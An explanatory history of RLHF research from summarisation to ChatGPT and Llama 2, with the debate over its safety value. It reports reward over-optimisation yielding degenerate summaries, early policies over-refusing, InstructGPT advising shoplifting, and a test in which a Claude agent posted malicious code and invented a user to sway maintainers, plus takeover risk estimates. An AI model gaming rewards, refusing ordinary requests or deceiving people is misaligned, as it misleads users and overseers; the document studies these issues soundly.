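A reward model that overvalues length or repeated titles is still useful if the policy doesn't exploit those errors. To test how far training could go, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier version of the reward model, weakening the KL penalty each time. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones.

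A little training against the reward model improved the summaries. With more training, the predicted scores kept rising, but people's actual preference for the summaries levelled off and then fell. Eventually, higher predicted scores went with worse summaries. According to OpenAI, quality peaked when the policy's summaries scored about as high as the top 1% of human-written ones. Beyond that point, the reward model was scoring text with almost no human-written equivalent.

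At a divergence of about 250 nats, the summary of a post about taking up gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Summaries of posts about a broken fridge, a flatmate's rent and a password left saved on a work computer followed almost the same template, including the misspellings, and most ended by begging for help. The summaries were long and still conveyed roughly what each post was about. The main models avoided this problem because the researchers kept the divergence well below this level. Later work measured how the point at which quality starts to decline depends on the size of the reward model and the amount of data.

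### Summarising books

People can read a Reddit post in a minute, but a novel is another matter. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, found that a labeller needed more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it. They wanted to know how people could supervise a model on work that they could not easily check themselves. Their answer was to break the task into pieces:

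1. A program cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens, or about 200 passages for a typical book.
2. The model summarises each passage in up to 128 tokens. It also sees as many of the preceding summaries as will fit.
3. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries together, and the model summarises the result.
4. The process repeats, with up to eight summaries at a time, until one summary covers the whole book.

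The same model, a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, did every step. At each step, labellers wrote or compared summaries of the text the model had just seen, which took minutes. The training followed the 2020 recipe except for a correction for length. Labellers had to treat each summary's length as its budget and choose the summary that used its budget better. After this change, length had no significant effect on their judgements.

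For the test, two labellers read each of 40 popular books published in 2020, too recent for GPT-3 to have seen in pretraining. According to OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, about the average for a human-written summary, and roughly another 15% scored 5. Most were much worse and often read like a list of events. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned the presidency.

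Some of these faults came from splitting the book into pieces. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand. The chapter makes clear that this means a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Labellers at the next level would not catch such an error, because they compared each summary with the summaries below it, not with the book. Errors also made supervision harder, since labellers agreed less when their source text was incoherent. Training on every level did no better than training on the passages and the first level above them, and the last 175B model was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues could not explain the decline or rule out a bug.

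"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" (2021) also compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on additional written summaries, which the 2020 project could not afford to do. The same trained labellers wrote summaries of passages and judged pairs of outputs from a smaller, 6B model. Supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 written summaries worked about as well as fine-tuning on 5,000 and then using reinforcement learning on about 5,000 comparisons. When the amount of data was doubled, 10,000 summaries plus 10,000 comparisons clearly beat 20,000 summaries. A comparison also took about 1.8 minutes, against 6.5 for writing a summary, so the advantage of reinforcement learning was larger for the same amount of human time.

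This is better evidence for feedback than beating Reddit users, because the model had good writers to imitate. But it comes from one task and one size of model. The kind of data and the training method both changed, so the advantage could come from the comparison data rather than from reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues asked whether other ways of training on human feedback, such as expert iteration, might be more efficient. In expert iteration, a model repeatedly learns to imitate improved versions of its own outputs.

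## From summaries to assistants, 2021–2022

By 2021, models trained with RLHF could write good summaries, but each model did only one kind of task. Over the next two years, researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind used the method to train assistants, models meant to carry out almost any request a user types. This made the labellers' work harder. A labeller can check a summary against the original text, but an answer to an open question has no such source. Labellers also have to consider harm, because the most helpful answer to someone planning a burglary is probably not the best one.

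### WebGPT: answers with sources

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser and trained it to answer questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum. At each step, the model saw the question and part of the current page, then issued a command, such as to search Bing, follow a link or quote a passage. After browsing, it wrote an answer based on the passages it had quoted. Labellers could check whether those passages supported the answer, which is much easier than researching the facts from scratch.

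GPT-3 had not been trained to use the browser's commands, so the researchers first fine-tuned it to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations. Labellers then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 16,000 of these comparisons to train a reward model. They tried two ways of improving the fine-tuned model with the reward model: PPO with a KL penalty, and best-of-n sampling.

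Best-of-n worked better than PPO. Labellers preferred the best of 64 answers from the 175-billion-parameter model to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. They preferred the PPO version's answers to the same baseline only 58% of the time, and combining the two methods was little better than best-of-n alone. In the summarisation work of 2020, best-of-n and PPO had produced about equally good text at the same average reward.

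Nakano and colleagues suggested several reasons. Best-of-64 uses far more computation per answer. It also makes 64 attempts at browsing, which helps when search results are unpredictable. The reward model had trained mostly on answers from the fine-tuned model and from best-of-n, so it may have been harder to exploit with best-of-n than with PPO. PPO also needs careful tuning, and it makes a model's outputs less varied, which leaves best-of-n less to choose from when the two are combined. The researchers did not test these explanations separately, but they did find that tuning the supervised model more carefully closed much of its initial gap with PPO.

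Labellers preferred the best-of-64 answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. A model that only imitates the demonstrators would not normally get past 50%, so this is decent evidence that using the comparisons improved the answers. But the approach rewards a model for finding sources that labellers find convincing, whether or not those sources are reliable. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish will bring success, the model answered that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought".

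*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes how DeepMind checked the quotations in GopherCite's answers. A program ensured that each quotation matched its source word for word, and people judged whether it supported the answer. DeepMind trained a reward model on these judgements and used it both to choose among sampled answers and for reinforcement learning. It also let the system decline to answer when confidence was low.

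### When preferences beat imitation

Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff, set out to build a general assistant that was "helpful, honest, and harmless". Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, began with a baseline that needed no human comparisons: a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a polite, accurate assistant. Because the prompt took up space and computation every time, they also trained a model to behave as if the prompt were there. This is called context distillation. With $C$ for the prompt, $p_0$ for the original model and $x$ for ordinary text, the loss is

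$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(x \mid C) \,\|\, p_\theta(x)\big)$$

This differs from fine-tuning on the prompt, which teaches a model to predict more text like the prompt rather than the text that would follow it. For example, a model that has just read the numbers from 1 to 63 predicts 64 next, but a model fine-tuned on that list doesn't start by predicting 64.

In the main experiments, the researchers tested when a preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) improves on imitation. From pairs of better and worse texts, they trained one model to imitate the better texts and used the Bradley–Terry loss to train another to score the better texts above the worse ones. They then tested how well each model could identify the better text in new pairs. They took the imitation model's choice to be the text with the higher average log-probability per token.

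The preference model did much better than imitation when quality was a matter of degree, as with the summaries from 2020. There was little difference when an output was either right or wrong, such as a Python function that passes or fails its tests. This makes sense, because when quality is graded, imitation means either discarding all but the best examples or learning from mediocre ones. The result for code may be less general. Similar work on maths problems had found a benefit from training a model to recognise correct answers, and Askell and colleagues thought their imitation baseline was unusually strong because it had already been trained on so much code.

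These tests measured how well a model recognises good text, not how well it writes. The researchers expected reinforcement learning to improve roughly in proportion, since how well a policy learns good behaviour should depend on how well the preference model recognises it.

Before fine-tuning preference models on human labels, they also trained them on cheaper data, using millions of pairs from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, where votes or the removal of vandalism show which text people preferred. With only 500 labelled pairs for the final task, this stage helped models with more than about a billion parameters. Results improved by about another five percentage points with 500 pairs, and two with 5,000, when the model learned in this stage to label each text "good" or "bad" instead of ranking the texts. A model that has learned to rank Reddit comments may have to unlearn that ranking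 before it can judge something else.

### InstructGPT: prompts from customers

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues described in March 2022, by applying the three-stage recipe to whatever its customers asked for. Customers rarely sent plain instructions to GPT-3, so the researchers had labellers write the first prompts. The labellers made up tasks, wrote instructions with several worked examples, and wrote prompts for the uses that people had named when applying for access to OpenAI's models. The researchers trained an early model on the labellers' answers and put it on the Playground, a web page where customers could try it. Most of the later data came from the prompts that customers typed there.

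The researchers took no more than 200 prompts from any one customer and removed personal information from the training set. They put each customer's prompts entirely in either the training data or the test data. Among the customer prompts, 46% asked the model to write something, 12% asked open questions, 11% asked for ideas and only 4% asked for summaries. Over 96% of the data was in English.

The three training sets contained these numbers of prompts:

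| Stage | Written by labellers | From customers | What labellers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | An example answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of four to nine answers |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The examples are less varied than the first row suggests, because the researchers made several prompts from one instruction by including different worked examples in each.

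About 40 contractors did the labelling. OpenAI chose them partly for their agreement with the researchers and their ability to spot sensitive content. When labelling training data, they put helpfulness to the user first, but in the final tests they put truthfulness and harmlessness first because the researchers cared most about those.

### Turning rankings into pairs

A labeller who ranks $K$ answers supplies $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, which is 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. This saves reading time, but the comparisons overlap. When the researchers shuffled them all together as separate examples, each answer could appear in $K-1$ different updates, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They solved this by putting all the pairs from one ranking into the same update and averaging the loss:

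$$L(\phi) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(y_w,\,y_l)} \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

The sum covers every pair in the ranking, where $y_w$ is the higher-ranked answer. Summing over the pairs also saves computation, because the reward model scores each of nine answers once and the scores are reused in all 36 pairs. The researchers used a single 6B reward model for policies of every size because training a 175B one was less stable.

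### Repairing the losses on standard tests

After PPO, the models did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax" and worried that it would give people a reason to use unaligned models. Their remedy was to keep training on some of GPT-3's pretraining text during reinforcement learning. The full objective is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{SFT}}\big) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_{\text{pre}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

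The first two terms are the familiar reward and KL penalty, both averaged over the prompts, where $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the supervised model. The third is ordinary next-token training on passages $z$ from the pretraining data. The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.02 and $\gamma$ to 27.8, and used eight pretraining passages for every answer the policy generated.

The table gives scores for the 175B models when the prompt included a few worked examples. F1 measures how much the words in an answer overlap with those in the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

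| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reading with arithmetic (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a continuation (accuracy) | 79.1% | 74.1% | 75.9% | 82.0% |

Mixing in pretraining text recovered most of the losses, and labellers liked the answers about as much as before. On DROP, however, most of the loss remained. With no worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.5, PPO alone 13.1 and PPO with pretraining text 15.2.

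Strengthening the KL penalty instead did not restore the 1.3B model's scores, even with a $\beta$ 100 times larger, which also greatly reduced the reward. The penalty may have failed because it compares the two models only on answers to customers' prompts, which are not much like the standard tests.

### What people preferred

Labellers preferred answers from the 1.3B InstructGPT to those from the 175B GPT-3. At 175B, InstructGPT beat GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a prompt that showed it how to follow instructions. Two of the researchers had competed to find the best such prompt, each working on it for an hour. Training InstructGPT took only a small fraction of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

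The 85% combines the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning. InstructGPT won about 73% of the time against the supervised 175B model, which is a better measure of what the later stages added. This figure still doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because those stages also used rankings for 33,000 prompts that the supervised model never learned from. The earlier work on book summaries hadn't isolated it either.

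InstructGPT also beat versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on two large collections of existing language tasks, winning 78% of comparisons against the FLAN version and 79% against the T0 version. Such collections favour tasks that a program can score, like classification and short questions. Those tasks made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

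The researchers checked whether their tests were biased in InstructGPT's favour. Prompts written for InstructGPT might suit it better than GPT-3, so they repeated the tests with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results were similar. The model might also have learned the quirks of the labellers who produced its training data, but a second group, who had produced none, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

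They then divided the training labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the remaining group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had trained on. The preferences were evidently not peculiar to a few individuals. However, the second set of labellers came from the same two agencies as the first, so the tests provide little evidence of how other people would judge the answers.

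On tasks where the answer should use only the text provided, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It gave about 25% fewer toxic responses than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but did no better without that request. It also did no better than GPT-3 on tests of social bias.

### Socks, pumpkins and shoplifting

Ouyang and colleagues described faults that remained in InstructGPT. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered several theories. The researchers attributed this to a shortage of training prompts with false premises. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. The researchers suspected that it hedged because they had told labellers to reward humility and the reward model had learned to do the same.

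More seriously, the model usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it suggested switching bar codes and bribing an employee. When asked to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3. Both happened because training prioritized helpfulness.

The researchers also reported whose preferences the model had learned. The labellers were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia. Among the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. They agreed with each other about 73% of the time, but most comparisons went to only one labeller each, to save money. OpenAI's researchers wrote the labellers' instructions. The prompts came from customers admitted from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees, so the customers were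 not typical of the public either.

### Separate data for help and harm

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, addressed the problem that InstructGPT had left aside. The Anthropic team started from a context-distilled model with 52 billion parameters and used no human-written example answers. Crowdworkers chatted with the model, chose between two replies at each turn, and continued the conversation from the reply they chose.

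For the helpfulness data, they asked for advice or help with a task and chose the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the more *harmful* reply. This kind of adversarial testing is called red-teaming. The researchers collected comparisons in three batches:

| Source of the replies | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
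|---|---|---|
| Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Mostly best-of-16 sampling | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models already trained with RLHF | 22,000 | 0 |

The researchers selected crowdworkers for the quality of their writing and mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The crowdworkers agreed with the researchers only about 63% of the time, compared with 77% in the summarisation project. The researchers didn't expect them to check facts, and they often preferred replies with web addresses that didn't work.

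The two goals conflicted. A preference model trained only on helpfulness data did much worse than chance at choosing the less harmful reply, and one trained only on harmlessness data did much worse than chance at choosing the more helpful one. A model trained on both kinds of data could learn both goals, and the conflict affected large models less. When the researchers gave the harmlessness data ten times its usual weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% for the 52B model.

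Reinforcement learning made the conflict more visible. Early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to how they had collected the data. Refusing scores very well on harmful requests and is easier to learn than being helpful. Each red-teaming conversation also continued from the more harmful reply, so later turns offered a choice between bad replies. The model learned what to avoid, but its training data rarely showed a good way to handle a harmful request, such as explaining why it was harmful and talking the user out of it.

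Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem. The researchers advised others to have people choose the better reply in both kinds of conversation. For its next project, *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic trained its starting models on human comparisons only for helpfulness and used AI feedback for harmlessness.

DeepMind gave its raters more guidance for the chatbot Sparrow, described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). Raters judged whether a reply broke specific written rules rather than whether it was harmful in general. Sparrow could also search Google and use the results in its reply.

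Bai and colleagues found no general alignment tax on large models, even without mixing in pretraining text. RLHF made small models worse on standard tests but improved the largest models on every test except one. This contradicts OpenAI's results less than it seems to, because OpenAI's biggest losses were in reading comprehension and translation, which Anthropic did not test.

### Weekly rounds of new data

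Anthropic collected its last batch of comparisons in rounds over about five weeks. In each round, the researchers trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its replies for about a week, added the results to the old data, and trained a new preference model and policy. They wanted comparisons between good replies, which were scarce in the original data and harder for the preference model to judge correctly. Its accuracy was 74% on the first batch but 67% on the last. Because RLHF makes a policy's replies less varied, the researchers gave crowdworkers several versions of the model at once.

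Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models, but these had trained on about 20% more data and with better settings. The researchers therefore ran a controlled test on helpfulness. Two policies had identical settings, but one used the 44,000 comparisons from the first batch and the other used the same number drawn equally from all three batches. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

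This rules out the amount of data as the explanation. It doesn't show that the new replies had to come from RLHF models, since a third of the mixture came from the best-of-16 batch. The crowdworkers may also have improved during the project. Still, the result fits the earlier finding from Atari games that a reward model needs fresh labels as the policy improves.

### Reward and the square root of KL

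Bai and colleagues also found that, for much of training, the preference model's score rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Doubling the gain in reward therefore required about four times the divergence.

A short argument explains why. Suppose training changes the policy by a small amount $\varepsilon$. The starting policy was not already optimised for the reward, so the reward normally rises in proportion to $\varepsilon$. The divergence, however, is at its minimum at the start, where its slope is zero, so the first term that matters is the squared one. With constants $a$ and $b$,

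$$\Delta r \approx a\varepsilon, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx b\varepsilon^2, \qquad \text{so} \quad \Delta r \approx \frac{a}{\sqrt{b}} \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

If a policy chooses evenly between two answers with rewards of 1 and 0, moving to a 60–40 split in favour of the better answer raises the average reward by 0.1, with a divergence of 0.020 nats from the original policy. A 70–30 split raises it by 0.2, with a divergence of 0.082 nats.

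If the relation holds, researchers can estimate how far a policy must move to earn a given reward. Bai and colleagues also speculated that it might help settle whether RLHF teaches new skills or only makes a model favour things it could already do. They guessed that the straight part of the curve might reflect the model favouring existing abilities. The line describes the preference model's score, which rose faster than people's actual preference for the policy's responses.

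### The deployed models and ChatGPT

The name InstructGPT is confusing because Ouyang and colleagues used it in their results for models trained with PPO and pretraining text, but also used it for the early Playground models, which had only been trained to imitate human-written answers. Many people assumed that the "instruct" models OpenAI sold had gone through the full RLHF process.

Most of OpenAI's instruction-following models had not been trained with reinforcement learning. In late 2022, OpenAI published an index of its models for researchers, which listed text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002 and two smaller models under a method called FeedME. This was supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7, so it used human feedback but no reinforcement learning. At least one online commentator who had treated text-davinci-002 as an example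 of RLHF issued a correction.

The index lists PPO for text-davinci-003, released in late 2022, but not for text-davinci-002. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* makes the same distinction. The usefulness of the earlier instruct models is therefore evidence that human feedback helps, but not that reinforcement learning does.

ChatGPT followed in November 2022. OpenAI said it had trained the model with RLHF, "using the same methods as InstructGPT", apart from slight differences in how it collected the data. For the supervised stage, trainers wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with access to suggestions from a model. OpenAI combined these conversations with the InstructGPT data, converted into dialogue. It did not publish the dataset sizes or a comparison showing how much each stage contributed.

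Jan Leike, a leader of the InstructGPT team, later said that ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable than what OpenAI had before, and that developers had been able to use the same basic models for almost a year. Leike said ChatGPT was better aligned with what people wanted, worked through dialogue and was easy to access on a chat page.

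## How the method became the standard, and the dispute over its value

The researchers who developed RLHF at OpenAI and DeepMind worked on AI safety. They saw training simulated robots and summarizing Reddit posts as practice for the harder problem of supervising systems whose work people can't easily check. Companies then adopted the method because it made chatbots that people liked using. Safety researchers still disagree about whether developing RLHF did more good than harm.

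### The original motive

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues pointed out that it is hard to write an exact reward for a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg, and that an agent that maximises a simplified reward may do something its designers don't want. They thought that being able to communicate people's actual goals to an agent would be a significant step towards solving this problem.

Researchers turned next to language, because people use it to explain complicated judgements. Ziegler and colleagues named three proposals that depended on language. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into parts and giving these to copies of a model. The model then learns to produce the combined answer by itself. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. In recursive reward modelling, models trained on human feedback help people evaluate the next,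 more capable model.

Stiennon and colleagues wrote in 2020 that a made-up fact in a summary is easy to spot and does little harm, but that more powerful systems would probably make subtler and more dangerous mistakes. They also warned that human feedback could train a model to manipulate people's beliefs or make people dependent on it.

Christiano recounted the project's history in the essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers Christiano talked to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in its deeper problems. Christiano started full-time at OpenAI in 2017 and considered beginning with computer-generated feedback, but Dario Amodei, then Christiano's manager, argued for using real people immediately. An early attempt with language models that year was not promising enough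 to expand. Christiano had hoped to finish a language version in the first half of 2018 and a prototype of amplification by the end of that year, but both took about two and a half times as long as planned.

### From OpenAI and DeepMind to Anthropic

Christiano and Amodei of OpenAI wrote the 2017 paper with Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg of DeepMind, and Tom Brown, who listed no employer. Amodei and Brown also co-wrote OpenAI's 2019 paper on fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences. They then co-founded Anthropic and co-wrote its 2021 and 2022 papers about training assistants.

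Other people moved between OpenAI and DeepMind. Geoffrey Irving started OpenAI's larger language team in 2018, then left for DeepMind and co-wrote its papers on GopherCite and Sparrow. Christiano took over the OpenAI team and left in early 2021 to work on theory. Leike, who had come from DeepMind, succeeded him and helped lead the work on InstructGPT. By 2022, all three companies had teams training language models on human preferences, each including someone who had worked on the early papers.

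### Why few outsiders could repeat the work

OpenAI published its methods in detail but released only some of what another group would need to use them. The 2019 code worked only with a 124-million-parameter model, while the published labels came from experiments with a model six times larger. For the 2020 project, OpenAI released the comparisons and the code to run its 1.3-billion-parameter models, but training a model takes far more computing power than running one. Outsiders could use GPT-3 only through OpenAI's service, so they couldn't apply their own reinforcement learning to it.

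Open software removed part of this obstacle. Leandro von Werra began TRL, a library now maintained by the company Hugging Face, in 2020 with code based on the 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues. RL4LMs, from the Allen Institute for AI, and trlX, from the research group CarperAI, followed in 2022. In April 2023, Microsoft released DeepSpeed-Chat, which ran all three stages of the InstructGPT recipe. These libraries didn't include a large set of new human comparisons, which remained expensive to collect.

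### GPT-4 and Llama 2

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and said it had fine-tuned the model with RLHF. OpenAI withheld details of the data and training method from its technical report, but reported that the model averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams before RLHF and 74.0% after. RLHF had evidently changed the model's behavior much more than its knowledge.

Meta published far more about Llama 2, which it released in July 2023. The company collected over 1.4 million comparisons of its own, more than 20 times as many as in OpenAI's summarisation project. As new batches arrived, Meta trained better reward models and used them to improve the chat model in two ways. *Llama 2* (2023) calls the first rejection sampling fine-tuning:

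1. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, writes several answers to each prompt.
2. The reward model scores them, and Meta keeps the best.
3. The model trains on the chosen answers by supervised fine-tuning.

This method uses best-of-n sampling to make training data, so the finished model has to write only one answer. The possible gain depends on how far the best answer outscores a typical one. If the median answer to a prompt scores 1 and the best scores 3, imitating the best could add up to 2 points, but if all the answers are alike, imitating the best adds nothing. Meta trained its smaller models on the 70B model's chosen answers instead of sampling from each smaller model.

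The second way was PPO, which Meta added only after the fourth version of the chat model. It applied PPO to the model produced by rejection sampling, then sampled again. Meta called the earlier versions RLHF too, although they were trained only to imitate selected answers. As with OpenAI's early instruct models, the success of a model described as RLHF was not necessarily due to reinforcement learning.

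Lambert, the textbook's author, wrote in the Interconnects newsletter article *Llama 2* that the chat models seemed to be on the same level as ChatGPT. Lambert also welcomed Meta's detailed paper at a time when research sharing was "at an all-time low". Other developers could now build on a strong chat model and read how Meta had trained it, though Meta kept its comparisons private.

### Whose preferences?

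The people giving the feedback have usually been contractors following researchers' instructions. In 2017, contractors compared clips of games and simulated robots. For the 2019 language project, OpenAI gave freelancers from Scale, a labelling company, written instructions and about 100 comparisons that the researchers had made. In 2020, OpenAI recruited labellers through Scale, another labelling company called Lionbridge, and Upwork, a site for freelancers. Of the 21 labellers who answered a voluntary survey that year, 45% were American and 30% Filipino. About 85% had a university degree, and none were over 59.

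Stiennon and colleagues said they defined a good summary by their own judgement and hired labellers because they didn't have time to make all the comparisons themselves. They kept labellers who worked quickly enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. The reward model was therefore meant to learn the researchers' preferences from the labellers' comparisons.

The choice of labellers can change which answer the reward model scores higher. Suppose 90% of one group and 20% of another prefer a blunt answer to a tactful one. If three-quarters of the labellers come from the first group, the blunt answer wins 72.5% of comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry model scores it 0.97 higher than the tactful one. If three-quarters come from the second group, the blunt answer wins only 37.5% and scores 0.51 lower. Reinforcement learning would then push the language model in the opposite direction, even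 though neither group's preferences have changed. More labels from the same workforce would only make the estimate of its average preference more precise.

Developers also discard information about how strongly people feel. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how companies document such choices, quotes a 2022 paper in which Anthropic describes how it handled crowdworkers' comparisons of replies. Anthropic left out ties and the weakest preferences and weighted the remaining comparisons equally, so a mild preference counted as much as a strong one.

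In *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning in Large Language Models for Subjective Human Preferences and Values* (2023), Kirk and colleagues surveyed 95 papers to examine, among other things, how researchers had collected feedback and from whom. They concluded that it was still unclear how to collect feedback without bias, especially for questions of value on which people disagree.

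*Entangled Preferences*, by Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, examined the assumptions behind the reward model. RLHF borrows from economics the idea that a number can represent a person's preferences, and from control theory the idea that a machine should maximise a number. In a control problem, the reward is part of the task's definition, but a person's preferences may change or conflict with other people's. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick thought researchers too easily treated rewards and preferences as the same thing. They also complained that companies credited reward models with much of their success but published very little about training or testing them.

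### Did RLHF help safety?

Christiano wrote the 2023 essay in reply to people in AI safety who thought RLHF research had done more harm than good. He argued that researchers need basic methods before they can study harder problems. He had never expected simple RLHF to be enough, because people can't always judge the consequences of what a system does, and a system might behave well only until it could resist correction. But debate and recursive reward modelling need the same machinery, and building it would show which predicted failures actually happen.

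One objection was that RLHF made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano answered that imitation worked nearly as well, that companies would have developed RLHF anyway, and that holding it back would only have led to a more sudden jump later. He guessed that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent. The GPT-4 exam results fit the related claim that RLHF makes models more useful without adding much to their underlying abilities.

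Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He credited this mostly to RLHF, which he called "approximately the only difference from GPT-3". That is wrong, because OpenAI had also improved the underlying model and trained it on written examples. Christiano thought the chat format and easy access mattered more, and that supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect. Habryka replied that such conversations would have been much harder to produce, and that RLHF gave developers finer control, for example over controversial statements.

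Habryka and Christiano were closer on the numbers than they first seemed. Christiano was willing to accept the $10 billion figure once Habryka explained that it was part of a total of $200–500 billion. Neither used a detailed model to estimate how far the release of ChatGPT had brought forward very powerful AI. Christiano guessed one to four weeks, and Habryka guessed 8 to 16, partly because he expected more of the new money to go directly towards building such systems.

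Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, made news in early 2023 for its hostile replies to users. Habryka cited a guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF and concluded that the alternative to RLHF was not commercially viable. This is weak evidence, because the training method was a guess and Sydney differed from ChatGPT in other ways, including its access to search results. But another participant reasonably objected that the evidence on Christiano's side, a modest advantage on ordinary test questions, may be a poor guide to how a model behaves when thousands of people are trying to provoke it.

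Habryka also doubted that other companies would have developed RLHF on their own. Habryka said that among labs focused on making AI more capable, only Anthropic had its own version, and many of its staff came from OpenAI. Habryka left out DeepMind's GopherCite and Sparrow, although DeepMind had also worked on the 2017 paper. There is stronger evidence against Habryka in translation and summarisation, where separate groups had fitted reward models to human ratings and used them to train their systems by 2018 and 2019. Somebody would probably have applied the idea to large language models, but perhaps not by 2022.

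Another commenter accepted that RLHF was coming anyway, but argued that safety researchers could have let others develop it and spent the time on ideas that worked with smaller models, since the methods meant to build on RLHF had worked poorly even with GPT-3. The commenter had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting with models about a hundredth of the size those methods turned out to need.

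The other main objection was that RLHF hides problems. Labellers penalise what looks bad, so a model may learn to produce work that looks fine but isn't, and its developers may stop looking for a deeper solution. Christiano replied that researchers can still study models without RLHF, and can also deliberately train a model with weak supervisors and have stronger ones check whether it has learned to mislead the weak ones. That is a good answer for researchers who have access to the models and the means to check them, but it doesn't help users who see only the finished chatbot, or show that a company under commercial pressure will run the checks.

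### Christiano's warning in 2026

In November 2026, Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, where the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton also spoke. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'*, for Forbes Australia, that both called RLHF a "temporary band-aid, not a cure", because training rewards a model for a high score and does not teach it to genuinely help people. Christiano gave the example of a Claude agent in a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The agent posted malicious code on GitHub, then invented another user to persuade the software's maintainers that its request was reasonable.

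The worry also applies to reinforcement learning without human feedback. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that developers train agents by reinforcement learning "to get as much reward as they can", which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. Replacing a human judge with a program may make the score harder to fake, but the agent still trains to maximise it. Christiano put the risk of losing control of AI at 15% over three years, an estimate that allows for governments or companies slowing down. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano, in the lectures, called an AI takeover in that time "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

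None of this contradicts the 2023 essay, which presented RLHF as a first step. But the essay's argument depended on better methods following, and they have been slow to arrive. In the interview *Paul Christiano*, published that month, Patel (2026) summarised Christiano's view that better grading would help for the next few generations of models, but that no current approach on its own had more than a 50% chance of keeping a superintelligence under control.

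## What happens when a reward model is optimised too far

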